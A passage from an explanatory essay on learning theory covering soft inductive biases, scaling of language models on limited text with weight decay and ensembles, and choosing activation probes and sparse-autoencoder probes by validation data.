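In some physics problems, building symmetry into a network has helped at every scale tested so far. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact. With augmentation and enough passes through the data, ordinary transformers became as data-efficient as ones with built-in symmetry, but they did worse at every computing budget. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies networks that predict the forces between atoms. Their error falls as a power of the computation, and the exponent is larger for networks with more built-in symmetry, so their advantage grows with scale. Image recognition probably differs partly because the laws of physics are exactly the same in every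 direction, whereas photographs are only approximately symmetric, since the sky, for example, is usually at the top.

### A large class with a soft preference

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that hard constraints such as convolution are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Wilson recommends a flexible class with a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some predictors that doesn't rule out the others. A fully connected network, for example, could have a penalty on every departure from convolution. For the two-by-six matrix above, with entries $W_{ij}$, this penalty would be

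$$\lambda\bigl[W_{13}^2+W_{16}^2+W_{21}^2+W_{24}^2+(W_{11}-W_{22})^2+(W_{12}-W_{23})^2+(W_{14}-W_{25})^2+(W_{15}-W_{26})^2\bigr].$$

The first four terms favour locality, and the other four favour weight sharing. With $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary fully connected layer, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a convolution. The hypothesis class is the same for every finite $\lambda$. Because the penalty refers to particular pixels, the learning rule no longer treats all rotations alike.

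Wilson cites experiments by Finzi and colleagues with a more practical method of this kind. A soft preference for rotational symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry in on molecules, whose properties don't change under rotation, and much better on data with only approximate symmetry or none. Wilson's own example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. On three regression problems of different complexity, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size.

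The argument also has a theorem behind it. Assign each predictor $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

Unlike the uniform bound in the first section, this bound doesn't get worse for a given predictor when the class grows, as long as that predictor keeps its weight. In the coin-flip example, suppose the good rule gets a weight of one half and the 1,000 coin-flippers share the rest equally. With 20 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term is 0.30 for the good rule and 0.51 for each coin-flipper. A learning algorithm that minimises the right-hand side therefore picks a coin-flipper only if that coin-flipper makes at least five fewer mistakes than the good rule on the 20 examples.

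But the theorem also holds if the weight of one half goes to a coin-flipper. The good rule then replaces the coin-flipper only if it makes at least five fewer mistakes, which happens in under half of samples. The bound remains true but is little help, because no predictor with a large weight fits the data well. This is the main objection to Wilson's case, and Sterkenburg and colleagues raised it earlier against compression-based bounds. Proponents of such bounds answer by pointing to the structure in real data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that every learning method, including deep networks, needs restrictive assumptions.

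If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network with ordinary random starting weights learns exactly as well as before, but, as Bachmann and colleagues note, a convolutional network does much worse. On the shuffled images, the penalty above would also favour the wrong predictors. Because the penalty is soft, the data could still override it, but only with enough examples. Wilson is right that a soft preference is safer for someone unsure of the symmetry, but the preference still has to come from knowledge of the task.

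A hard constraint also takes much less computing, because the penalty has to act on all 201 million weights of the fully connected layer described earlier, while the convolution has only 1,728. d'Ascoli and colleagues call their method highly impractical for this reason and suggest relaxing only the weight sharing. *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) varied the strength of the built-in structure in small networks and found that an intermediate strength may be best at moderate computing budgets.

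## Larger language models trained on a fixed text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a text is the average, over the text's tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each one. A loss of 3.43 is equivalent to guessing evenly among $e^{3.43}\approx 31$ tokens, one of which is correct. Larger models usually have lower loss on held-out text, but developers have usually trained them on more text too. When the training text is fixed, a larger model can have higher held-out loss. This case is becoming more relevant because web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on training language models quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

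### Padding a transformer with zeros

A transformer whose blocks add to a running sum of width $d'$ can reproduce one with a smaller width $d$. It uses the smaller model's weights, with zeros for all weights that read from or write to the new coordinates and for the output weights of any extra attention heads, hidden units and layers. The running sum then consists of the smaller model's values followed by zeros.

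Normalisation layers need a correction. Many current models divide each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}} .$$

Padding with zeros leaves the sum of squares unchanged, but the wider network divides it by $d'$ instead of $d$. The normalised values come out too large by a factor of $\sqrt{d'/d}$, so the learned gains $g_i$ must shrink by the same factor. Going from a width of 1,024 to 2,048, for example, means multiplying them by 0.71. (Software also adds a small constant under the root, which has to be rescaled for an exact match.)

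Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and the added zeros change that mean. The fix is to first adjust the narrow network so that everything it adds to the running sum has mean zero. This doesn't change its predictions, because each block and the output layer already subtract the mean.

The wider class therefore contains the narrower one. Larger models have also been observed to do better after training, but no theorem establishes this for transformers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that the rigorous theory of scaling does not yet cover them.

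### Less text for the same computation

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a model twice as large sees half as much text. The usual guide to this trade-off is the *Chinchilla scaling law*, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe $E$ as the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, the second term as the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third as the loss added by training on too little text. The three terms correspond roughly to the unavoidable error, the approximation error, and the estimation and optimisation errors together. Researchers estimate the five constants from many small training runs. For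 a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^\alpha=\beta B/D^\beta$.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the constants to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. With their values, training a 100-million-parameter model on a budget of $10^{19}$ operations covers 16.7 billion tokens and gives a loss of 3.06. The same budget covers only 2.8 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model, which gives a loss of 3.32. Training the larger model on all 16.7 billion tokens would take six times as many operations and give a loss of 2.62. The larger model does worse on the fixed budget because it is trained on fewer tokens, not because it overfits.

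The formula predicts that for any fixed $D$, a larger model is better. But it was designed for training that uses each passage once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, objects that the formula can't represent overfitting and doesn't distinguish the number of examples seen from the number of different examples available.

### The cost of repeating text

When text runs out, training can go through it again. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on repeated text and found that their losses exceeded the Chinchilla prediction by an amount that grew with the number of passes and with model size, and shrank with the amount of text. The simplest of their formulas for $U$ different tokens and $r$ passes after the first is

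$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{\bigl(U(1+r)\bigr)^\beta}+P\,r\,\frac NU .$$

Repetition lowers the third term but adds a penalty. With the text and the number of passes fixed, the second term falls with $N$ while the penalty rises, so there is a best size:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\alpha A\,U}{P\,r}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)} .$$

Beyond $N^*$, a larger model has higher loss.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect using the same training recipe for every model size. On the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. For half a billion tokens, they estimate from a fit that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they studied, using more computation beyond that point, for either a larger model or more passes, raises the loss.

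A second pass over the training text is still nearly as useful as new text. Chai and Xiong estimate that each token in that pass is as useful as 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Qin and colleagues find that the total benefit of repetition has a limit, which larger models reach sooner.

The two papers disagree about how the value of repeated tokens changes when a model has more text per parameter. Qin and colleagues infer from a fitted formula that it falls, while Chai and Xiong compare runs on repeated text with measured one-pass runs and find that it rises. The direct comparison is more convincing because the fitted formula doesn't allow for repetition doing harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

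### Weight decay tuned for each size

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used the standard weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes separately for each size. Even with this tuning, the largest model had a higher loss than the one with 600 million parameters, and a tenfold increase in size never lowered the loss by as much as 0.1. Their best loss with these settings was about 3.75.

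The training loss suggests overfitting, because when all four models made four passes over the data, it fell with size while validation loss still rose. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The 600-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the largest is twice as wide but has only 16, so zero-padding can't embed the smaller model in the larger one. The difference in validation loss between the two was also small, about 0.02, although it had the same sign with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

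*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,u ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $u$ the step that the optimiser computes from the gradient. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the ridge penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight but not the decay, so the match is only approximate.

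A rough calculation shows how weak the standard weight decay of 0.1 is. Eight passes over 200 million tokens, in batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, take about 6,100 steps. Suppose the learning rate peaks at 0.001 and averages half of that. Over the whole run, a weight that receives no gradient keeps 74% of its starting value with a decay of 0.1, but less than 0.01% with a decay of 3.2. With the stronger decay, a weight stays large only if gradients from the training text keep pushing it in the same direction.

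Kim and colleagues then tuned learning rate, passes and weight decay together. From the best settings so far, they tried the next higher and lower value of each, moved to any that gave a lower loss, and stopped when none did. They found these settings:

| | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
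| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay is about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in model size. The 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, well below the best result at any size with the usual weight decay. The hypothesis classes did not change, so the whole improvement comes from the learning rule.

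The tuning has to be repeated for each model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay for all four models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Using the smallest model's number of passes for all four made the loss level off much earlier. This dependence on tuning resembles that of ridge regression in "More features than training examples", though no theorem guarantees that tuning will have the same effect for these language models.

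To estimate what even larger models would achieve, they fitted a curve to the four losses, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43 .$$

By this formula, an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of that, so a larger model would reduce the loss very little.

The curve has three free constants and was fitted to only four points, so a good fit is weak evidence for its shape. Repeating the fit with other random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02, but that doesn't test whether the same curve continues beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues advise treating the floors as rough estimates.

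### Several small models instead of one large one

An *ensemble* combines models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. As they added 300-million-parameter models, the loss approached an estimated floor of 3.34. Three models were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated floor for a single model of any size. When each member trained for roughly twice as many passes over the text with half the weight decay, the ensemble's estimated floor fell to 3.27. Each member then overfits more and does worse alone, but averaging removes much of the error that the members don't share.

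Adding members comes with a guarantee that adding parameters lacks. The loss on a token $y$, as a function of the logits $z$, is

$$\ell(z)=\ln\sum_v e^{z_v}-z_y ,$$

which is convex. The average logits of $K+1$ models equal the average of the $K+1$ results obtained by leaving out one model at a time. By convexity, the larger ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of those $K$-member ensembles. If all members are trained independently in the same way, the expected test loss therefore never rises when one more joins. This holds for any text and any model size, but it doesn't say whether an ensemble beats a single large model of equal cost.

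Most of the ensemble's advantage doesn't require a larger class. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight models, which had a loss of 3.32, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. This is also lower than the floor of 3.43 estimated for infinitely large models, so that floor comes from the training method rather than from a limit on what the models can express.

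A single teacher also helped. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a student of the same size. The student reached a loss of 3.44 when trained on both the generated text and the original text, and 4.07 when trained on the generated text alone.

The gains also appeared on question-answering tests. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.7% for the tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model and 63.0% for an ensemble of five 300-million-parameter models, which have about as many parameters in total. An ensemble of five of the largest models reached 64.4%. Size and ensembling therefore complement each other, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as model size and the number of models both grew without limit.

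### Tests in 2026

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the size comparison on 100 million tokens. Depth, width and the number of attention heads all grow together in their models, which avoids the flaw in the earlier comparison. The table shows validation losses and the tuned settings:

| | 72 million | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million | 1.4 billion |
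|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
| Tuned passes, weight decay 0.1 | – | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 | – |
| Everything tuned | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Tuned weight decay | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Tuned passes | 32 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The tuned losses confirm Kim and colleagues' main result under similar settings. The rise in the first row can't come from repetition, since each passage appears once. One pass allows only about 380 training steps, so the larger models may have stopped training too early. In the second row, loss still falls with model size at the standard weight decay, but the largest model in these runs has 664 million parameters, which is below the size at which Kim and colleagues saw a reversal.

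Xu and colleagues also found that additional text lowered the loss more for large models than for small ones. The Chinchilla formula cannot represent this because its terms for size and text are separate. A formula that combines the two fitted their results and those of Kim and colleagues much better.

Lovelace and colleagues ran the largest tests. With 250 million tokens and standard weight decay, they doubled the computation and, as their formula recommended, went from 700 million parameters and five passes to 3 billion parameters and two passes. *Perplexity*, which is $e$ to the power of the loss, rose from 22.9 to 23.1. With a weight decay of 1.0, they used the same increase in computation to go from 550 million parameters to 1 billion, at six passes each, and perplexity fell from 21.7 to 20.3. On 500 million tokens, a model with 2.5 billion parameters and strong decay had a perplexity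 of 16.6, compared with 18.2 for one with 5 billion parameters and standard decay.

In their fits, the stronger decay cut the penalty coefficient $P$ by about 70%. If the other constants stayed the same and $\alpha$ were 0.34, the value usually cited for Chinchilla, the best model size would be about two and a half times as large. The useful size that Chai and Xiong found for a fixed text therefore depends on their training recipe.

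Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay raised the loss at every computing budget when each passage appeared only once. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the best value depends on how the model is trained and may be 0.1 or higher.

The main evidence against steady improvement with size comes from *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026). They estimated rules for the settings from small runs instead of searching at every size. Their weight decay grows with the parameter count $N$ as $N^{0.40}$ and with the number of passes to the power 0.66. Going from 150 million parameters and 16 passes to 600 million and eight would raise it by only 10%, whereas it quadruples in Kim and colleagues' table. The two groups used different optimisers, so the rules need not agree.

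Baron and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens. With fixed settings, the loss was lowest, at 3.35, with $10^{19}$ operations, and rose with more computation. Adjusting the settings lowered the loss and postponed the rise, but single models still got worse at the largest budgets. The rules for adjusting the settings may not have suited models or numbers of passes so far beyond those used to estimate the rules, so this doesn't refute the result of Kim and colleagues, who searched for settings at each model size. Ensembles with adjusted settings kept improving, to a loss below 3.20 at $10^{20}$ operations.

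Whether to train an ensemble depends on how much computation is available. By the rule of thumb of Baron and colleagues, training two models is better than training one above roughly $1.4\times10^4\,U^{1.9}$ operations, where $U$ is the number of different tokens in the training text. This threshold is about $2\times10^{19}$ operations for 100 million tokens and $2\times10^{21}$ for a billion. Below it, making a single model larger or training it for more passes is better. The rule comes from models with at most 398 million parameters and 400 million different tokens, so the figure for a billion tokens is an extrapolation.

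## Adding probes to a toolkit and choosing by validation

In the previous cases, a single model became larger. Researchers can also enlarge the set of methods they try, train each one, and keep whichever does best on *validation* data, which are labelled examples held out from training. The larger set contains all the old methods, so the lowest test error in the set can't rise. But the method that wins on validation data can have a higher test error than the old winner, because a method can do well on a limited sample by luck, as in the coin-flip example. Choosing by validation does have a guarantee that doesn't depend on how large or complicated the methods are.

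### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at every layer for each token it reads. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations, for instance to detect whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations, $w^\top x$, with a threshold. Probes add little compute because the language model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

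A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ with mostly zero entries, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Training determines the offset $b$ and the directions $d_i$, which serve as a dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry $z_i$, called a *latent*, stands for one recognisable concept. For example, one latent responds to mentions of living rooms.

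A classifier trained on latents has no information that the activations lack, since the latents are computed from them. If it predicts better than a classifier trained on the activations, it must have a better inductive bias. When examples are scarce, a few meaningful latents might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations.

### Testing the larger toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from the last token of each text, mostly in the language model Gemma-2-9B.

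The original toolkit had five methods, each tried with ten settings: logistic regression (a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The expanded toolkit also included SAE probes, which select the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differ most between the two classes and fit a logistic regression to them. Two latent counts and three dictionary sizes gave six new probes.

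They scored each probe by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first with the original toolkit and then with the enlarged one. The difference between the two test AUCs is the gain from adding the new probes.

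With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Validation picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average test AUC did not meaningfully improve in any setting. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

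They also flipped up to half of the labels at random. Because this corrupts the validation labels too, they skipped the selection step and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. Selection can still work when labels are flipped at random, but it is harder. If a fraction $\rho<1/2$ of validation labels is flipped, a classifier with risk $R$ has an expected validation error of $\rho+(1-2\rho)R$. The ranking of the classifiers stays the same, but with 40% of labels flipped, the differences in expected error shrink to a fifth, and detecting them takes about 25 times as many examples.

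This may explain why SAE probes first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, as Subhash and Josh, who led the study, recount in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had been taking the highest test score in each toolkit, which can never fall when the toolkit grows, for the same reason as in the containment inequalities. When they selected by validation score instead, they could not reliably find the better method.

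The result also depended on what else was in the toolkit. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes each latent's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token. The share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they then added to the original toolkit a probe that also uses every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

### What validation guarantees

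Suppose we have trained $K$ predictors and now measure each one's error on $m$ validation examples, using a loss between 0 and 1. The examples played no part in training and come from the same distribution as the test data. The $K$ predictors form a finite class that was fixed before we looked at these examples, so the uniform convergence bound from the first section applies, with $K$ in place of $|H|$ and $m$ in place of $n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every validation error $V$ is within

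$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the corresponding risk. Let $\hat h$ be the predictor with the lowest validation error and $h^*$ the one with the lowest risk. By the same three steps as for empirical risk minimisation,

$$R(\hat h)\le V(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le V(h^*)+\varepsilon\le R(h^*)+2\varepsilon=R(h^*)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}} .$$

For ten candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.11 with 1,000 validation examples and 0.011 with 100,000. The term doesn't depend on the number of parameters in each candidate, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 validation examples, it is still only about 0.15.

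If the smaller model is one of the candidates, the chosen predictor's risk exceeds the smaller model's by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound approximates the inequality that containment alone does not provide.

With each setting counted as a separate candidate, the SAE probes raised the number of candidates in the toolkit test from 50 to as many as 110. With 205 validation examples (a fifth of 1,024), this increases the last term only from 0.27 to 0.29. The formula doesn't apply exactly to AUC, which averages over pairs of examples, but it suggests why adding the probes did little harm. The formula is also far too loose to rule out the slight decline that Kantamneni and colleagues found.

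AUC can be very noisy when one class is rare. For a useless probe, its standard deviation on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}},$$

a standard formula that Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use to determine how much data a probe needs. With 505 examples of each class, this is 0.018. With 10 positive examples and 1,000 negative ones, it is 0.092, although the total is the same.

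### When richer probes win

The probe that Kantamneni and colleagues added to the original toolkit is an *attention probe*. It learns one vector, $q$, that determines how much weight each token gets and another, $v$, that scores the tokens:

$$f(X)=\frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top x_t}\,v^\top x_t}{\sum_t e^{q^\top x_t}} .$$

With $q=0$, the attention probe weights all tokens equally and becomes a linear probe on the average activations, so the attention class contains that linear class.

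Attention probes often do better than linear ones. On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.975 for attention probes and 0.944 for logistic regression. Their own linear probe reached 0.814, which they attribute to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Comparing a richer probe with a poorly trained linear one can therefore overstate the richer probe's advantage.

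*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a much larger gap between probes that predict a language model's final answer from its activations while it reasons. The attention probe was right 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%. Both used the same training settings, so the linear probe may have been poorly tuned, but that seems unlikely to explain a 56-point gap. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which suggests that the probe trained on the true labels was using information already in the activations.

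The evidence on nonlinear probes is more mixed. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained small neural networks and linear probes to detect whether a language model had answered a trivia question correctly. They had at least 643,000 training examples per model. The probes learned from one set of questions, TriviaQA, and were then tested on two others as well. Each cell gives the AUC of the neural network, followed by that of the best linear probe:

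| | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.67 |

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes are enough to detect false answers. It compares several linear probes from the same hypothesis class. A probe using only the difference between the average activations for true and false answers had an AUC of about 0.83. Correcting for correlations among the activations, using a regularised estimate of them, raised the AUC to 0.92. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights reached about 0.95. Apparent gains from nonlinear probes may therefore come from comparing them with badly estimated linear probes.

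Bhandari and colleagues tested this explanation with a much larger training set. Regularising the estimated correlations made almost no difference, so poor estimation can't account for the gap. However, their labels may favour nonlinear probes. They append the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe predicts whether that word is right. If the activations encoded the answer's correctness and the appended word separately, a neural network could combine the two to predict the label, but a linear probe could not. This design prevents probes from relying on clues such as answer length, but it makes the results a weaker guide to tasks with ordinary labels.

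Theory shows that a richer probe can't always outperform a linear one. Hai and Li consider two classes whose activations follow Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance. The best linear probe then has the highest AUC possible for any classifier, so a nonlinear family of probes has the same approximation error and can only add estimation or optimisation error.

### When validation and test data differ

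The guarantee fails if the validation data come from a different source than the test data. On TriviaQA validation data for Qwen, the neural network had the highest AUC, 0.79, and the difference-of-averages probe had the lowest, 0.54. On PopQA, the difference-of-averages probe was the best of the four. Part of the reversal may come from labelling, since the models often asked for clarification on PopQA, which was scored as wrong.

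Kramár and colleagues found a more serious failure with a probe that uses several *heads*. Each head scores every token and keeps its highest score, and the probe adds these up. A probe with 20 heads can reproduce one with 10 by setting the extra scoring vectors to zero. Yet going from 10 heads to 20 raised the weighted test error from 5.4% to 38.1%, mainly because the larger probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts and the smaller one only 8%. A long prompt gives each head more chances to produce a high score. Neither the training nor the validation data contained long prompts, so validation couldn't reveal the problem.

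### Comparing two models on the same examples

The guarantee treats the candidates' errors separately, but two models often make many of the same mistakes. Suppose a larger model corrects 30 of a smaller model's errors on 1,000 validation examples and makes 20 new ones. Its error rate is 1 percentage point lower. To find the standard error, score each example $+1$ if only the larger model is right, $-1$ if only the smaller one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, and its standard error is

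$$\sqrt{\frac{50/1000-0.01^2}{1000}}\approx0.007,$$

or 0.7 points. The gain is 1.4 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from about $-0.4$ to $2.4$ points. If the two models were equally good, each of the 50 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

If we had tested the models on separate samples of 1,000 and found error rates of 10% and 9%, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points. Testing both models on the same examples removes the variation that affects them equally. At the same rates of disagreement, about 2,000 examples would make the gain twice its standard error.

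The larger model is still the better guess if it takes no more resources to use. But a small gain on 1,000 validation examples is weak evidence that the model is better, and weaker still if the model was chosen as the best of many candidates. If ten independent models all have a true error rate of 10%, the lowest validation error among them will average about 8.5%. An unbiased estimate of the chosen model's error therefore requires a separate test set.

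### Structural risk minimisation

*Structural risk minimisation* selects a model without setting any data aside. Before seeing the data, choose nested classes $H_1\subset H_2\subset\dots$ and give each a positive weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the uniform convergence bound for $H_k$ with failure probability $w_k\delta$. Then return the predictor that minimises

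$$\hat R_S(h)+\varepsilon_{k(h)},$$

where $k(h)$ is the smallest class that contains $h$. Like $C_p$ and AIC, this adds a correction to the training error, but the correction is a worst-case bound instead of an estimate.

The same chain of inequalities as for validation shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is within $2\varepsilon_k$ of the best predictor in $H_k$, for every $k$ at once. As with the weighted bound for single predictors in "Fully connected networks that contain convolutional ones", adding larger classes doesn't weaken the guarantee for a small class that keeps its weight. Sterkenburg uses this guarantee to defend a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, on the grounds that a reliable bound requires the preference.

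The bounds are usually too loose for choosing among modern models. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations at each layer, so a linear probe on them with an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 2,305. With 1,024 training examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1.5, which is too large to constrain an error rate, which can't exceed 1. Validation can still compare such probes, because its guarantee depends on the number of probes and not on their VC dimension. It also doesn't require ranking the classes by simplicity.

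### The cost of splitting the data

Examples used for validation can't be used for training, which matters most when one class has few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with as few as one to ten positive examples. For their main results, they fixed the settings in advance because they had no positive examples to spare for validation.

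*Cross-validation* uses every example for both training and testing. It divides the data into parts, or *folds*, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each fold has been the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues changed their procedure with the number of examples. With more than 128 examples they held out a fifth of the data, with 13 to 128 they used six folds, and with 4 to 12 they held out two examples at a time. With two or three examples they could only choose by training score.

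Even cross-validation scores models trained on less than the full data, which can favour the smaller one. In the earlier regression example, the 25-column regression overtakes the five-column one at 66 examples. With 80 examples available, the expected test errors are:

| Procedure | Training examples | 5 columns | 25 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 20 | 60 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| Five folds | 64 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
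| Ten folds | 72 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Train on everything | 80 | 1.60 | 1.46 |

On average, a single split and five-fold cross-validation both favour the smaller regression, although the larger one would do better after retraining on all 80 examples. Ten-fold cross-validation avoids this error but requires ten fits per model. The guarantee above doesn't apply directly to cross-validation, because each fold tests a different predictor and the training sets overlap.

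### The cost of reusing a validation set

The guarantee also requires that the candidates not depend on the validation examples. Reusing those examples breaks this condition when earlier scores influence what people try next. For example, if the labels are coin tosses, every classifier has a risk of 50%. Someone could score 500 random guessers on 1,000 validation examples, reverse the answers of any that are right less than half the time, and take a majority vote of all 500. The guessers would then average about 51.3% accuracy on the validation examples, and the vote would reach about 71%, but its accuracy on new examples would still be 50%.

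For 501 candidates fixed in advance, the bound would limit the gap between validation error and risk to 7 points with 95% probability. Here the gap is 21 points, because the validation labels were used to decide whether to reverse each of the 500 guessers in the vote. Those decisions can produce up to $2^{500}$ different votes, and a valid bound has to cover all of them.

Automated search makes it easy to reuse the same validation data many times. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The search closed about half the gap in test error between an attention probe and the best possible performance, but test results improved less than expected from the validation scores. The researchers attributed part of the apparent progress to lucky random starting weights and reduced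 this effect by training each design several times. The validation and test data came from different sources, which may also have contributed to the shortfall.

The same problem can occur with test sets. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge using test scores to decide which autoencoders and how many latents to use, which they call a slight leakage. If anything, this should have helped the SAE probes, so it doesn't explain why adding them failed to improve the toolkit.
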